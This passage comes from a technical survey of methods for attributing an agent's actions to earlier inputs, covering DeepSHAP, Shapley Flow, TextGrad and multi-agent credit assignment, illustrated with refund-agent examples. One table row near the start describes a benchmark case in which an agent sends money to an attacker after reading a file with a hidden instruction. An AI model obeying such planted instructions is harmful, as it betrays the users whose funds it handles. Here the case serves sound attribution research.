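| Spread of a failure | Searching for a customer by email a second time | The first search, which used a wrong email address | The error message, the agent's request for another address and the customer's correction |
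| Unsafe behaviour | Sending money to an attacker | A file containing a hidden instruction | A search of past transactions and its result |

Tokengeist assigns roles by who wrote the turn, but here the customer's "yes" is an intermediate and a tool result can be a source. The failure example is more debatable, because the wrong email address came from the customer one turn before the search. Naming the question reduces the ambiguity but evidently does not remove it. Human reviewers questioned the chosen source in 17.6% of the benchmark's cases, each time because another source was also plausible, and then agreed on one.

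### Scoring the history for a particular question

The method of Liu and colleagues uses a small open model as a surrogate reader. The reader sees the history followed by a choice between the action that the agent took and an alternative without the part in question. For the ZIP code, the alternative is to act without committing to that value. The method then measures how strongly each earlier token affects the reader's preference, and increases the scores of tokens that resemble the question:

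token score = size of gradient × exp(similarity / τ)

The setting τ controls how much the similarity counts. To score a turn, the method adds up its token scores and divides by the square root of the number of tokens, so that long turns do not score highest just because of their length. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

The full system runs three such readers. If all three rank the same turn first, that turn becomes the source. Otherwise, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model chooses the source from the turns in any reader's top three. The system then combines the three rankings to select up to four later turns as intermediates.

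The readers do respond to the question. In 40 histories, Liu and colleagues replaced the question with a different kind of question about the same action. They measured the mean reciprocal rank of the original source, which is 1 if the source always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. It fell from 0.67 with the original question to 0.36 with the replacement, while the correct source for the replacement question scored 0.70. The pattern was similar when the two questions were about different values in the same action, where the original source's score fell from 0.52 to 0.18.

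A surrogate model did not have to behave like the agent to find sources well. On histories that Qwen 3.5 9B had produced, two Granite models were less likely than Qwen to choose the recorded action, but they ranked the annotated sources higher. This supports using surrogates to find sources in a transcript. It also confirms that the scores reveal little about the agent's own computation, and Liu and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

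### Strong on policies, weak on values

On 1,041 questions about GPT-4.1's actions, the system identified the source 64.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 61.2% to 67.8%). Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models that Liu and colleagues prompted directly, identified it 60.4% of the time (57.3% to 63.6%), and the two intervals overlap. When Liu and colleagues left out every case that a reviewer had questioned, the system scored 70.4% and Claude 67.9%, but Claude was slightly ahead when the four kinds of question were weighted equally. The two are probably close in accuracy overall. The system has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 7.4 seconds per question compared with Claude's 14.1.

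The average also hides large differences between kinds of question.

| Question about | Source found by the system | Source found by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy basis | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Origin of a value | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Spread of a failure | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour | 94.8% | 98.8% |

Claude often chose a general statement of what the agent can do instead of the clause that governed the action. For values, the system often chose a later mention instead of the first one. Such mistakes made up 73% of its errors on these questions. In the ZIP code example, it chose the address change in step 17 instead of the tool result in step 12.

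Asking the Qwen model to choose every time, even when the three readers agreed, raised accuracy on these questions from 36.5% to 45.1%. Giving the model each reader's top five turns raised accuracy further, to 51.5%. Recursion might also help, because explaining step 17 could lead back to step 12. Liu and colleagues score the history only once per reader, and neither they nor Tang and colleagues tested the combination.

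## Passing credit between separate models and agents

The methods described so far need someone who can read the whole transcript and, in most cases, run a model over it. But a pipeline can span several companies. A bank's lending model may use a credit score and a fraud score from two other companies, neither of which will share its model. The bank can explain its decision in terms of the two scores, but a rejected applicant needs to know what lowered those scores.

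*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) proposes DeepSHAP, which extends a rule from DeepLIFT, an earlier method that passes credit back through the layers of a neural network. When different companies own the models in a series, DeepSHAP lets each company explain its own model and exchange only credit with the others.

### The rescale rule

DeepSHAP works backward from the final output:

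1. Explain the last model. Each of its inputs, including any score from an earlier model, gets credit for part of the output's change from the baseline.
2. Divide each score's credit by the amount the score itself changed from the baseline. This gives the credit per unit of change.
3. Multiply the result by what each upstream input contributed to the score's change.
4. Repeat until all the credit is on original inputs.

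For an input A that feeds an intermediate value m with baseline m′, the rule is

credit of A = (A's contribution to m) × (credit of m) / (m − m′)

An input that feeds several intermediate values gets the sum of these amounts.

For example, suppose step 2 of the refund agent gives each request a score instead of deciding it. A note containing "eligible" is worth two points and a receipt (C) is worth one:

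m = A · B

y = 2m + C

All the inputs are 1 and their baselines are 0, so the score rises from 0 to 3. Explaining step 2 assigns 2 units of credit to the note and 1 to the receipt. The note changed by 1, so its credit per unit of change is 2. In step 1, the purchase date (A) and the unopened item (B) each contributed ½ to that change, so each gets ½ × 2 = 1, the same credit as the receipt.

These are also the end-to-end Shapley values. If we introduce the facts in random order, the receipt always adds one point, and whichever of A and B comes second adds two, so A and B average one point each.

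The rule is exact here because step 2 is linear. Each additional unit of m adds two points, regardless of m's current value or whether there is a receipt, so the same rate applies to every change that A or B could make to the note. Chen, Lundberg and Lee state this result for chains in which every model is linear, but the rule is also exact here, even though step 1 multiplies its inputs. In the original refund agent, step 2 multiplies the note by the receipt. The next section covers that case.

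The division in the second step ensures that each model passes back exactly as much credit as it receives. If the contributions to m are complete, they sum to m − m′, so multiplying each by (credit of m) / (m − m′) makes them sum to the credit of m. Any complete base method works. Chen, Lundberg and Lee use DeepLIFT for neural networks, TreeSHAP (a fast way to compute Shapley values) for decision trees, and an exact formula for linear models.

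DeepSHAP divides each upstream contribution by the total change in the upstream model's output, which turns the contributions into shares. CAGE does much the same when it normalises a row, but DeepSHAP keeps negative contributions. Suppose an applicant's income raises a credit score by 40 points and a late payment lowers it by 39. The score rises by 1 point, so the shares are 40 and −39. These shares are correct if the bank's model is linear in the score, because each is multiplied by the small credit that model assigns to a one-point rise.

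If the two effects cancel exactly, the change is zero and DeepSHAP can't divide by it. It sets the result to zero instead, so neither input gets any credit even though one helped the application and the other hurt it. The total credit is still correct because the score didn't change, but the credit for each input is wrong, even in a chain of linear models.

### One baseline for the whole chain

All the companies have to measure change from the same baseline applicant, so the bank's baseline for the credit score must be the score that the credit company's model gives that applicant.

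The refund score shows what goes wrong when the two steps use different baselines for the note. Suppose the owner of step 1 uses a baseline without A or B, which makes the note's baseline 0, while the owner of step 2 uses an average value of ½ as the note's baseline. Step 2 then gives the note a credit of 2 × ½ = 1. The owner of step 1 divides this credit by the note's change from its baseline of 0, which is 1, so A and B get ½ each. The three scores now sum to 2 instead of 3, and the receipt looks twice as important as A or B.

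Chen, Lundberg and Lee recommend averaging the results over many baselines. When they explained an image classifier using a single all-black baseline, dark pixels got little credit even when the object was black, because those pixels barely differed from the baseline. Using 1,000 training images as baselines and averaging the results largely removed this bias.

The choice of baselines also determines what the scores measure. In a model that predicted mortality, a 74-year-old man's age and sex mattered a great deal compared with the general population. Compared with other older men, his sex no longer mattered and his physical activity mattered more. The companies in a chain must therefore agree on a list of baseline people. They must also do the division separately for each baseline person, because the credit per unit may differ, and average the results only at the end.

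### Explaining a loan across three models

Chen, Lundberg and Lee tested this on real applications for home-equity credit, although they trained all three models themselves. They divided 22 features among a fraud model, a credit model and a bank's model. The bank's model combined the other two models' scores with its own features to predict whether the applicant was a good risk. Its predictions were moderately accurate, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.681, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

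Explaining the bank's model alone showed that the fraud and credit scores were very important. Passing the attribution back through the models that produced them showed that the fraud score relied heavily on how long ago the applicant opened their oldest account, and the credit score on the time since their last delinquency.

To check the rankings, the researchers set the five features with the most positive or most negative scores to baseline values and measured how the prediction changed. DeepSHAP did about as well as the best alternatives, KernelSHAP and IME, which estimate Shapley values by sampling. It was several orders of magnitude faster, and the alternatives needed access to all three models.

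They found much the same with a neural network that extracted features from handwritten digits for a decision-tree model. When they hid the top 10% of pixels, DeepSHAP beat KernelSHAP and matched IME with a fraction of the computation. In their earlier paper, *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019), DeepSHAP did slightly better than both on simulated data, perhaps because the sampled estimates were noisy.

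This is good evidence that passing credit between models can rank inputs about as well as treating the pipeline as one function, but weaker evidence that the individual values are right. These pipelines were also only two models deep. The journal version, *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (2022), renames the method G-DeepSHAP and acknowledges that it gives biased estimates of the true Shapley values in exchange for speed.

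The scores can also depend on where one model ends and the next begins. If the bank bought the credit company and merged the two models, an applicant's explanation could change even though every decision stayed the same. Chen, Lundberg and Lee suggest using DeepSHAP for debugging and exact methods or simpler models for high-stakes decisions. Lending is high-stakes, but they argue that exact methods are not feasible when companies keep their models private.

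### What changes when the message is text

When a credit score rises from 650 to 700, the rule divides by the change, 50. The refund agent's note is text, so there is no numerical change to divide by. With A and B, the note might be "Eligible: unopened, bought ten days ago", and without them, "Not eligible: purchase date missing". The analyst has to choose a number to represent the note before applying the rule.

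One option is to record whether the note contains "eligible". This works only if the analyst already knows that step 2 looks for that word, but attribution is largely meant to find out what step 2 relied on. The note's log-probability is more general, and its shares would still sum to one. But it describes the whole note, including parts that step 2 ignored, such as the greeting in the earlier example.

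Models that exchange fixed-length vectors avoid this problem, because the rule can divide each coordinate's credit by that coordinate's change. It can't do the same with the tokens of two notes, because the notes may differ in length and wording.

The baseline is also harder to get right. It should be whatever step 1 writes when A and B are missing, but many text methods compare the note with a blank. Suppose step 1 writes "not eligible" without A and B. With the receipt present, the agent grants a refund with probability 0.98 after an "eligible" note, 0.02 after a "not eligible" note and 0.5 after a blank. The "eligible" note's credit is 0.96 compared with the "not eligible" note but only 0.48 compared with the blank, so using the blank halves the credit that should reach A and B.

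Finding the right baseline takes at least one extra run of step 1, and several if the model samples its output. CAGE with sentence deletion avoids these runs, but it compares each sentence with a gap in the text rather than what the model would have written from a different prompt.

### Giving credit to the links

DeepSHAP explains each model separately and then joins the results. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) starts with a causal graph of the whole system, in which arrows show which variables affect which others, and assigns credit to the arrows rather than the variables.

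In their example, the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, which determine whether the pavement is wet, and a model predicts whether it is slippery. A method that considers only the model's direct inputs gives the season no credit, while one that considers only original causes gives the season all the credit and the sprinkler none. If all the variables share one total, the season loses credit only because the graph includes the intermediate steps. This loss resembles absorption in a text pipeline.

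In Shapley Flow, each link carries the current value of its source. Cutting a link leaves the receiving variable using the source's baseline value. Shapley Flow starts with every variable at its baseline and lets the links deliver their new values in different orders, because cutting one link at a time would give duplicated inputs no credit, as leave-one-out ablation does. A link's credit is the average change in the final output when it delivers a new value.

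The scores must also be consistent wherever we draw the boundary between inputs and model. The scores of the links that cross any boundary sum to the total change in output, and a link that crosses several boundaries has the same score at each. Wang and colleagues show that only one way of assigning credit meets these conditions and extended versions of the usual Shapley conditions.

To see how this works in a shared context, suppose the refund score also gives one point directly for a recent purchase date, so that y = 2m + C + A. The total change is 4, and the links get the following credit:

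| Link | Credit |
|---|---|
| A to note | 1 |
| B to note | 1 |
| Note to score | 2 |
| A to score | 1 |
| C to score | 1 |

The credits on the four links leaving the original inputs sum to 4, as do the credits on the three links reaching the score. The note's credit of 2 is the same credit that A and B passed into it, measured one step later, so it does not reduce theirs. The table also separates A's direct influence from its indirect influence through the note.

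Shapley Flow works with discrete variables and any kind of model, but it requires evaluating every step on many mixtures of real and baseline values. Companies that don't want to share their models would have to answer each other's queries, and a language model might write a different note each time.

*Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models* (Singal, Michailidis and Ng, 2021) proposes a related method, the recursive Shapley value, which measures how the effect of changing the original inputs flows through a graph. Like the previous method, it is the only one that satisfies its own set of conditions, so the choice between them depends on which conditions the analyst accepts.

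Singal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small linear graph:

X₃ = 5X₁, X₄ = X₂, X₅ = X₂

Y = X₁ + X₃ + 2X₄ + 2X₅

When X₁ and X₂ both change from 0 to 1, Y rises from 0 to 10. X₁ contributes 1 directly and 5 through X₃, while X₂ contributes 2 through X₄ and 2 through X₅. In a linear graph, multiplying the weights along each path gives that path's exact effect. Nonlinear graphs need a rule for dividing up interactions, such as the Shapley value. *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models* (Singal and Michailidis, 2024) compares several causal definitions of how an effect spreads.

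### Scoring agents from a finished workflow

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid the missing number by breaking messages into statements. Their method divides credit among agents, using one finished transcript and no reruns:

1. Start with the points that the final answer earned on a scoring rubric.
2. Have a language model trace each point back to the earlier statements that support it, and record which agent made each statement.
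3. Find the smallest groups of agents whose statements are enough to support the point.
4. Divide the point among the agents using Shapley values.

In one example, agent A supplies background, B finds the key evidence, C rewrites it, D writes a summary, and E uses B's evidence to write the answer. The trace shows two groups of agents that could support the answer, {B, E} and {B, C, E}. The method drops the second because B and E are enough without C. B and E each get half the credit, and the other agents get none.

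The method also handles duplicated work. Suppose another agent, F, had independently found the same evidence, so that the answer needs E and either B or F. With 1 for an agent that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the support for the answer is

E·B + E·F − E·B·F

The method divides each term equally among the agents in it. E gets ½ + ½ − ⅓ = ⅔, while B and F get ½ − ⅓ = ⅙ each. Leave-one-out ablation would give B and F no credit.

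Jiang and colleagues compared the method with exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions, each answered by three agents. Computing the exact values required running and scoring all seven non-empty groups of agents.

| Method | Rank correlation with exact values | Error | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic cooperative game | 0.814 | 6.61 | 13.7 |
| Leave-one-out ablation | 0.575 | 15.08 | 54.8 |
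| Language model judging overall contributions | 0.479 | 12.90 | 13.7 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 95.9 |

The method used 85.7% fewer calls than the exact calculation because it analysed one run instead of seven. With four agents, the exact calculation needs 15 runs, one for each group of agents, so the reduction rises to 93.3%.

This was an easy test for a method meant to trace influence through a workflow. The agents worked independently on separate parts of each question, and the system combined their answers afterwards, so no agent built on another's output. Jiang and colleagues also left out rubric items on which the judge was inconsistent. The results show that a language model can often identify which agent contributed what, but they don't show that it can trace credit through a chain of agents.

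A second experiment used more complex workflows for meeting summaries, numerical reasoning, legal rules and medical safety. The researchers inserted false information into each agent's output and measured how far the final score fell. On average across the four workflows, the rank correlation between an agent's credit and the drop in score was 0.87 for medium and strong errors and 0.61 for weak ones. When the researchers removed agents instead, the correlation was 0.81. These correlations are sensitive to small changes in ranking when a workflow has few agents. With five agents, for example, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9.

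Some agents contributed little content but could ruin the result when they failed. Credit for a successful run is therefore a poor guide to which agent needs the most protection. The scores also depend on how the language model interprets the transcript. Jiang and colleagues report that different models produced different graphs but similar scores, and they do not claim that there is one correct graph.

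### Passing criticism back in words

Textual gradients use written feedback instead of numbers. In TextGrad, the best-known version, a language model criticises the final output and sends its feedback to the last step. At each step, a critic reads the step's output, its instructions and the feedback from later steps, then writes feedback for that step. Another model call uses this feedback to rewrite the step's instructions.

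Suppose the refund agent grants a refund for an opened item. The critic might generate feedback for step 2 that the refund broke the rules because the note was wrong, and then feedback for step 1 to check the item's condition before writing "eligible". The developer gets a specific suggestion, which a score of 0.4 for the note wouldn't provide.

But this feedback guides optimisation and does not measure influence. It has no baseline and no total to preserve, and the changes it suggests might improve the output without addressing what caused it. For example, adding a recheck of every note to step 2 could prevent the mistake even though the error began in step 1. A correct answer may receive no criticism, although its inputs influenced it just as much.

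In *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested how feedback changes as a pipeline gets longer. They extended a four-step code-writing pipeline to 20 steps by adding stages that reformatted or documented the code without changing what it did. TextGrad's feedback grew from about 2,000 tokens to over 32,000 because each step added its own comments to those it received.

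Summarising the feedback kept it short but made it vague. A correction that named an undefined variable could turn into advice to improve the code's quality. The share of steps that improved after receiving feedback fell from 36% in the shortest pipeline to 5% in the longest. Most of this fall probably came from passing feedback back through the pipeline, because the researchers' own method, which criticises each step locally, fell only from 37% to 33% on the same pipelines. The added stages probably also had less to improve, which could explain part of the fall.

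This evidence comes from the developers of a competing method, although one of them also worked on TextGrad, and they lengthened the pipeline artificially. The growth in tokens is also less alarming than their description of it as context overflow, because 32,000 tokens is only a quarter of the 128,000 that the paper gives as an example of a model's limit.

In *TextResNet*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that feedback can also attribute an error to the wrong step. A correct step may have to compensate for bad input, or feedback about a later mistake may change an earlier step that was working. Their system keeps the text each step adds separate from the text it received. A language model then sorts the feedback into local and upstream errors, and the system passes only the upstream errors further back.

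On HotpotQA, with a five-component pipeline, TextGrad scored 24.9 and TextResNet scored 46.2. Ordinary step-by-step prompting without optimisation scored 33.9, so TextGrad apparently made this pipeline worse. Chen, Deng and colleagues report the same figures for TextGrad and ordinary prompting, but the two papers share two authors, and the matching figures appear to come from one set of measurements rather than an independent replication.

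Better tracing explains only part of TextResNet's gain. Sorting the feedback added 4.5 points, routing it added 1.0, and keeping each step's additions separate added 7.3. The largest gain, 8.5 points, came from focusing more of the optimisation effort on steps with many local errors. Huang and colleagues describe depth as a stress test rather than the only cause of the problem, because their largest gains came in deep pipelines whose steps depended strongly on each other.

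They also tested the sorting on errors with a known origin by shuffling the first step's outputs between questions, so that later steps received irrelevant text. At the final step, TextResNet correctly attributed the error to the input in 96% of cases. However, every planted error came from upstream, so a system that always attributed errors to its input would have scored 100%.

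## What nonlinear steps do to combined scores

DeepSHAP was exact for the refund agent that adds up points because that agent's second step is linear. The original agent multiplies instead. Step 1 computes m = A · B from the purchase date (A) and the unopened item (B), and step 2 computes y = m · C, where C is the receipt. As shown earlier, combining the Shapley values of the two steps gives ¼ to A, ¼ to B and ½ to C. Shapley values for the whole pipeline give each fact ⅓, which makes more sense because the agent refuses the refund if any of the three is missing.

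The receipt gets the higher combined score only because the agent checks it later. Some other nonlinear steps only distort the sizes of the scores, while others hide a necessary input or credit one that had no effect. In the examples below, every input is 1 and has a baseline of 0 unless stated otherwise. Most of the combined scores use the rescale rule, which splits an intermediate value's credit in proportion to what each input contributed to its change.

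### When combining scores is exact

Plain gradients combine exactly, by the chain rule of calculus:

∂y/∂A = Σₖ (∂y/∂mₖ) · (∂mₖ/∂A)

where the sum covers every intermediate value mₖ. For the refund agent, ∂y/∂m = C = 1 and ∂m/∂A = B = 1, so A's gradient is 1. Differentiating A · B · C directly gives the same result. But a gradient describes only tiny changes around the actual input. The three gradients here sum to 3, although removing all three facts changes the output by only 1.

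Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, warn that the chain rule generally fails when ratios of larger changes replace gradients. Their formula for this is misleading because its terms cancel. The rule does hold if each step has one number as input and one as output. It fails when a step has several inputs that interact, because the credit for one input then depends on the values the others had while it changed.

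Shapley values combine exactly if every step after the first is linear. Suppose the last step is y = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … . The credit of mₖ is wₖ times its change Δmₖ, so the rescale rule passes A the amount

(A's contribution to mₖ) × wₖΔmₖ / Δmₖ = wₖ × (A's contribution to mₖ)

Summing this over all the intermediate values gives A's end-to-end Shapley value, because the Shapley value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the Shapley values. The first step can be nonlinear, as long as the analyst calculates its Shapley values exactly.

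This argument cancels Δmₖ, so it works only if every intermediate value has changed. Chen, Lundberg and Lee do not mention the case where a value does not change in their proof for linear chains, although their method sets the result to zero in that case.

Text pipelines rarely meet these conditions. For example, the probability of a refund cannot rise above 1, so a step that responds strongly to one piece of evidence must respond less to the next. Combined scores for such pipelines are approximations, and how far to trust them depends on the kind of nonlinearity.

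### Facts that matter only together

Step 2 of the refund agent has two inputs, the note and the receipt. When a step multiplies its inputs, the input that arrives last in a given order gets all the credit for that order. The note and the receipt each arrive last in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit, and the note's half is then split between A and B. When the three facts arrive separately, each arrives last in a third of the orders and gets a third of the credit.

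The gap grows as the chain gets longer. Suppose an agent needs ten facts and checks two in its first step and one in each later step. The combined score is ½ for the last fact, ¼ for the one before it, and so on down to 1/512 (about 0.2%) for each of the first two. Scoring the chain end to end gives every fact 10%, so the combined scores wrongly suggest that the early facts hardly mattered.

Integrated Gradients produces the same contrast. It moves all the inputs from their baselines to their actual values together, so at a fraction t of the way, A, B and C all equal t. For the whole pipeline, ∂y/∂A = B · C = t², and the integral of t² from 0 to 1 is ⅓, so A gets ⅓. B and C also get ⅓ each. But if an analyst explains step 2 separately, the note moves in a straight line too, so m = t. The note and the receipt then get ½ each, and A and B get ¼ each.

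When A and B move in a straight line, the note m = A · B moves as t². Halfway along the path, the separate explanation uses 0.5 for the note, while the real pipeline would produce 0.25.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed a score called conductance that follows the true path. It measures how much of an input's Integrated Gradients credit flows through a particular unit inside a network. The credit that A sends through m is

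(A − A′) · ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂m) · (∂m/∂A) dt

Both derivatives use the whole pipeline's values at point t. Here ∂y/∂m = C = t and ∂m/∂A = B = t, so A contributes ⅓ through the note. B contributes the same amount, so the note gets ⅔ and the receipt gets the remaining ⅓. The conductances in any one layer always sum to the total change in the output.

| Method | Note | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values or Integrated Gradients, combined step by step | ½ | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
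| Conductance | ⅔ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Shapley values or Integrated Gradients, end to end | – | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |

The combined scores have the right total and signs, but they can rank the inputs in the wrong order when the inputs interact. Suppose step 2 also adds 0.1 points directly for a recent purchase date, so y = m · C + 0.1A. End to end, A now ranks first with 0.43, and B and C get 0.33 each. The combined scores are 0.35 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.50 for C, which puts C, the receipt, first.

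### What it costs to follow the true path

End-to-end Shapley values correct the ranking, but they require running the whole pipeline on every combination of facts. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that some of these mixtures of real and baseline inputs may be unlike anything in the model's training data, which could distort the scores.

Conductance needs far fewer evaluations, but the analyst must be able to differentiate every step. Dhamdhere and colleagues found their own version slow and limited one of their tests to 100 images for this reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, then showed that a unit's total conductance equals

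∫₀¹ (∂y/∂m) · (dm/dt) dt

This is Integrated Gradients applied to the hidden layer, along the path the layer actually takes. To approximate it, the analyst records m at each point on the path, multiplies each small change in m by the gradient there, and adds up the results. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of points, and the method no longer needs a separate sum over every input.

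Two companies might also be able to use the formula to compute exact end-to-end Integrated Gradients without sharing their models. The owner of step 1 could send the value of m at each point on the path, and the owner of step 2 could return the gradient at each of those points. DeepSHAP exchanges only one credit per baseline, so this method would take perhaps 20 to 300 times as many messages, or one much longer message. Both models would have to accept numbers and have usable gradients, so m could not be a note made of words.

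Following the true path is better in theory, but the evidence in practice is mixed. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje compared conductance with the rescale rule on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They reset a tenth of the units in a layer to their baseline values and checked how well the units' scores predicted the change in output. In the first layer, the mean error was 458 for conductance with ten points and 454 for the rescale rule. In the second, it was 256 for conductance and 255 for the rescale rule. Conductance took 564 seconds and the rescale rule took 14 seconds, although more efficient batching would have reduced the difference.

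That test scored one hidden layer at a time, so it does not show how errors build up over a chain. Dhamdhere and colleagues reported better results when they used conductance to find the filters in an image network that were most useful for recognising a class. Classifiers that used only the five highest-scoring filters averaged 69% accuracy over four tasks, compared with 57% for the next-best method, gradient times activation. With 20 filters, the gap was smaller, at 88% against 84%.

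Sometimes a different output score removes the interaction. Taking the logarithm turns a product into a sum, so combined scores would be exact if each missing fact multiplied the probability of a refund by a fixed factor. But the refund agent's probability of granting a refund is about the same whether one fact is missing or all three are, so its log-probability is not a sum of separate effects either.

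### Thresholds and caps

Many steps respond only once there is enough evidence. Suppose an agent gives one point for A and two for B, and pays one unit of compensation for every point above the first:

m = A + 2B

y = max(0, m − 1)

The customer has three points and gets two units. The rescale rule gives m a credit of 2 for a change of 3, or ⅔ per point, so A gets 0.67 and B gets 1.33. The end-to-end Shapley values are 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B. A adds nothing if it arrives first, because one point does not pass the threshold, and one unit if it arrives second. B adds one unit if it arrives first and two if second.

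End-to-end Integrated Gradients gives 0.67 and 1.33, the same as the combined scores. It raises A and B together, so each is at the same fraction of its full value when the total passes the threshold. The disagreement here therefore comes from two different definitions of credit, and combining the scores introduces no error if the analyst wanted Integrated Gradients.

Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar disagreement over how to assign credit for the smaller of two numbers, and say that preferring either result is somewhat subjective. Suppose a shop refunds the price of an item up to a limit, and the price is 3 and the limit is 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the limit, while Shapley values give ½ to each. The rescale rule can also give everything to the limit. In the paper that introduced DeepLIFT, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*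 (2017), Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje consider this misleading because both numbers are relevant.

For a single threshold on a weighted sum, the rescale rule gets the total and the signs right. If all the weights are positive, it also cannot reverse the order of the Shapley values, because adding an input worth more points to any given set of inputs raises the result at least as much as adding one worth fewer. But it can separate inputs that should tie, or credit an input that made no difference. Suppose the agent grants a refund to anyone with at least two points, and A is worth one point and B two. The refund then depends only on B, but the rescale rule still gives A a third of the credit.

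DeepLIFT has an alternative called the RevealCancel rule, which separates the inputs that raise a sum from those that lower it. It calculates exact Shapley values for these two groups and then divides each group's credit among its members in proportion to their contributions. In the refund limit example, DeepLIFT writes the refund as

y = price − max(0, price − limit)

In the second term, max(0, price − limit), the price raises the difference by 3 and the limit lowers it by 1. The Shapley values for this term are 2.5 for the price and −0.5 for the limit. Subtracting these from the direct contributions, 3 for the price and 0 for the limit, gives ½ for each, which matches the end-to-end result.

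RevealCancel would not help with A and B in the compensation example, because both raise the sum and so belong to the same group. Putting each input in its own group would make the scores exact. Chen, Lundberg and Lee describe a general trade-off in which more groups give a closer approximation but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of groups. Two groups take four evaluations of the nonlinear function, and ten take 1,024.

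In the handwritten digit test, DeepLIFT's default settings, which use RevealCancel on some layers, reduced the mean error in the second layer from 255 to 146 and took 15 seconds, barely longer than the rescale rule alone. So correcting how credit passes through thresholds helped much more than following the true path did, at least in that network.

### Copies that hide each other

Leave-one-out ablation gives both inputs zero when either would be enough, as with the two copies of the receipt earlier.

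A pipeline can create such copies itself. Suppose the agent writes a note and then a summary, and both repeat that the customer bought the item ten days ago. Step 2 grants the refund if it finds this fact in either place and the customer attached a receipt:

m₁ = A, m₂ = A

y = max(m₁, m₂) · C

Removing either the note or the summary leaves the other in place, so ablation gives both a score of zero. The receipt scores 1. When the analyst traces these scores back, the receipt gets all the credit and A gets none. Yet if the analyst removes A and reruns the agent, both copies disappear and the agent refuses the refund.

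The ranking in this example is badly wrong, since end-to-end Shapley values give A and the receipt ½ each. The scores still sum to 1, so checking the total would not reveal the error. CAGE's normalisation would not help either, because the receipt already has all the weight in the row.

Using Shapley values at step 2 only partly fixes this. The receipt gets ⅔ and each copy gets ⅙, so A gets ⅓ in total. With k copies, A gets

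1 / (k + 1)

Five copies would reduce A's score to ⅙, although the decision depends on A as much as before. Reasoning models often restate the question and repeat earlier results, so a combined trace could rank a fact lower because the model mentioned it more often.

The best fix is to treat all the copies as one node. The agent then has one note and one receipt, and A gets ½. Copies are easy to find if they use the same words, but a model may paraphrase a fact or leave it implicit in a later calculation. Searching for copies by deletion takes many tests. A conversation of 77 sentences, the average length in Tokengeist's ConFETTI dataset, has 2,926 pairs to delete and 73,150 groups of three.

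Deleting sentences at random can reveal some copies without a search for them. If each sentence has a 50% chance of deletion, two copies both disappear in a quarter of the trials, so a linear model fitted to the results will give them positive scores. Five copies all disappear in only one trial in 32, or about twice in 64 trials, which is too few for a reliable score.

### Positive and negative routes that cancel

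An input can affect the answer in opposite ways through two intermediate values. Suppose a customer paid a delivery charge (x). One sentence of the agent's reasoning adds the charge to the amount paid (m₁), and another adds it to the amount the shop keeps (m₂). If z is the price of the item, the refund is

y = m₁ − m₂ + z

with m₁ = m₂ = x. The delivery charge has no effect on the refund. Step 2 gives m₁ a score of 1, m₂ a score of −1 and z a score of 1. If the analyst keeps the signs, x gets 1 − 1 = 0 and z gets all the credit, which is correct.

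CAGE sets m₂'s negative score to zero before normalising, so m₁ and z get ½ each. All of m₁'s share comes from x, so the trace attributes half of the refund to the delivery charge and half to the price. These scores still sum to 1, but they wrongly rank the two inputs as equal.

Dropping negative scores can also reverse a sign. Suppose the last step is y = m₁ − 3m₂ + 3z instead. The delivery charge now lowers the refund by 2, but the trace gives it a positive score of ¼.

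Keeping the negative scores fixes both examples because step 2 is linear. But signed scores can become unstable, which is why Walker and Ewetz dropped them. When large effects nearly cancel, a small error in either one can greatly change the normalised scores. In the original equation, suppose z is only 0.1 and the base method makes a 5% error, scoring m₁ at 1.05 instead of 1. The scores then sum to 0.15, and x has a net score of 0.05. After normalisation, x gets a third of the credit although it has no effect.

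One compromise is to keep the signs but divide each row by the sum of its absolute values. No path could then have a weight above 1, so scores could not grow out of control in a long chain. In the original example, x would get 0 and z would get ⅓. The ranking would be right, but the scores would no longer sum to the total. The method would take no more computation than CAGE does now. Walker and Ewetz mention signed graphs and other kinds of normalisation as future work.

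### Intermediate values that end where they began

As the credit score example showed, the rescale rule passes nothing back when positive and negative contributions to an intermediate value cancel exactly. Suppose

m = A − B

y = m + C

Here m ends at its baseline of 0, so the trace gives both A and B a score of 0, although their end-to-end scores are 1 and −1. The total is correct, but both signs are lost and A no longer ranks above B.

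Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje replace the ratio with the gradient when a value is close to its baseline. Here step 2 has a gradient of 1 with respect to m, so A correctly gets 1 and B gets −1. This requires only one gradient calculation. If the model is private, its owner can send the gradient along with the credit.

The gradient is less reliable if the step bends at the baseline. With y = max(0, m), the end-to-end Shapley values are ½ for A and −½ for B. The gradient is 0 just below the baseline and 1 just above it, and neither value gives the right scores. RevealCancel gives the right scores because it handles A and B separately before they cancel.

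A change that is nearly zero can be worse than one that is exactly zero, because the analyst gets no warning. Suppose B is 0.99 instead of 1, and the agent approves a request whenever m = A − B is above zero. The small surplus of 0.01 is enough for approval, so m gets a credit of 1. Dividing by 0.01 gives

A: 1 × 1 / 0.01 = 100

B: −0.99 × 1 / 0.01 = −99

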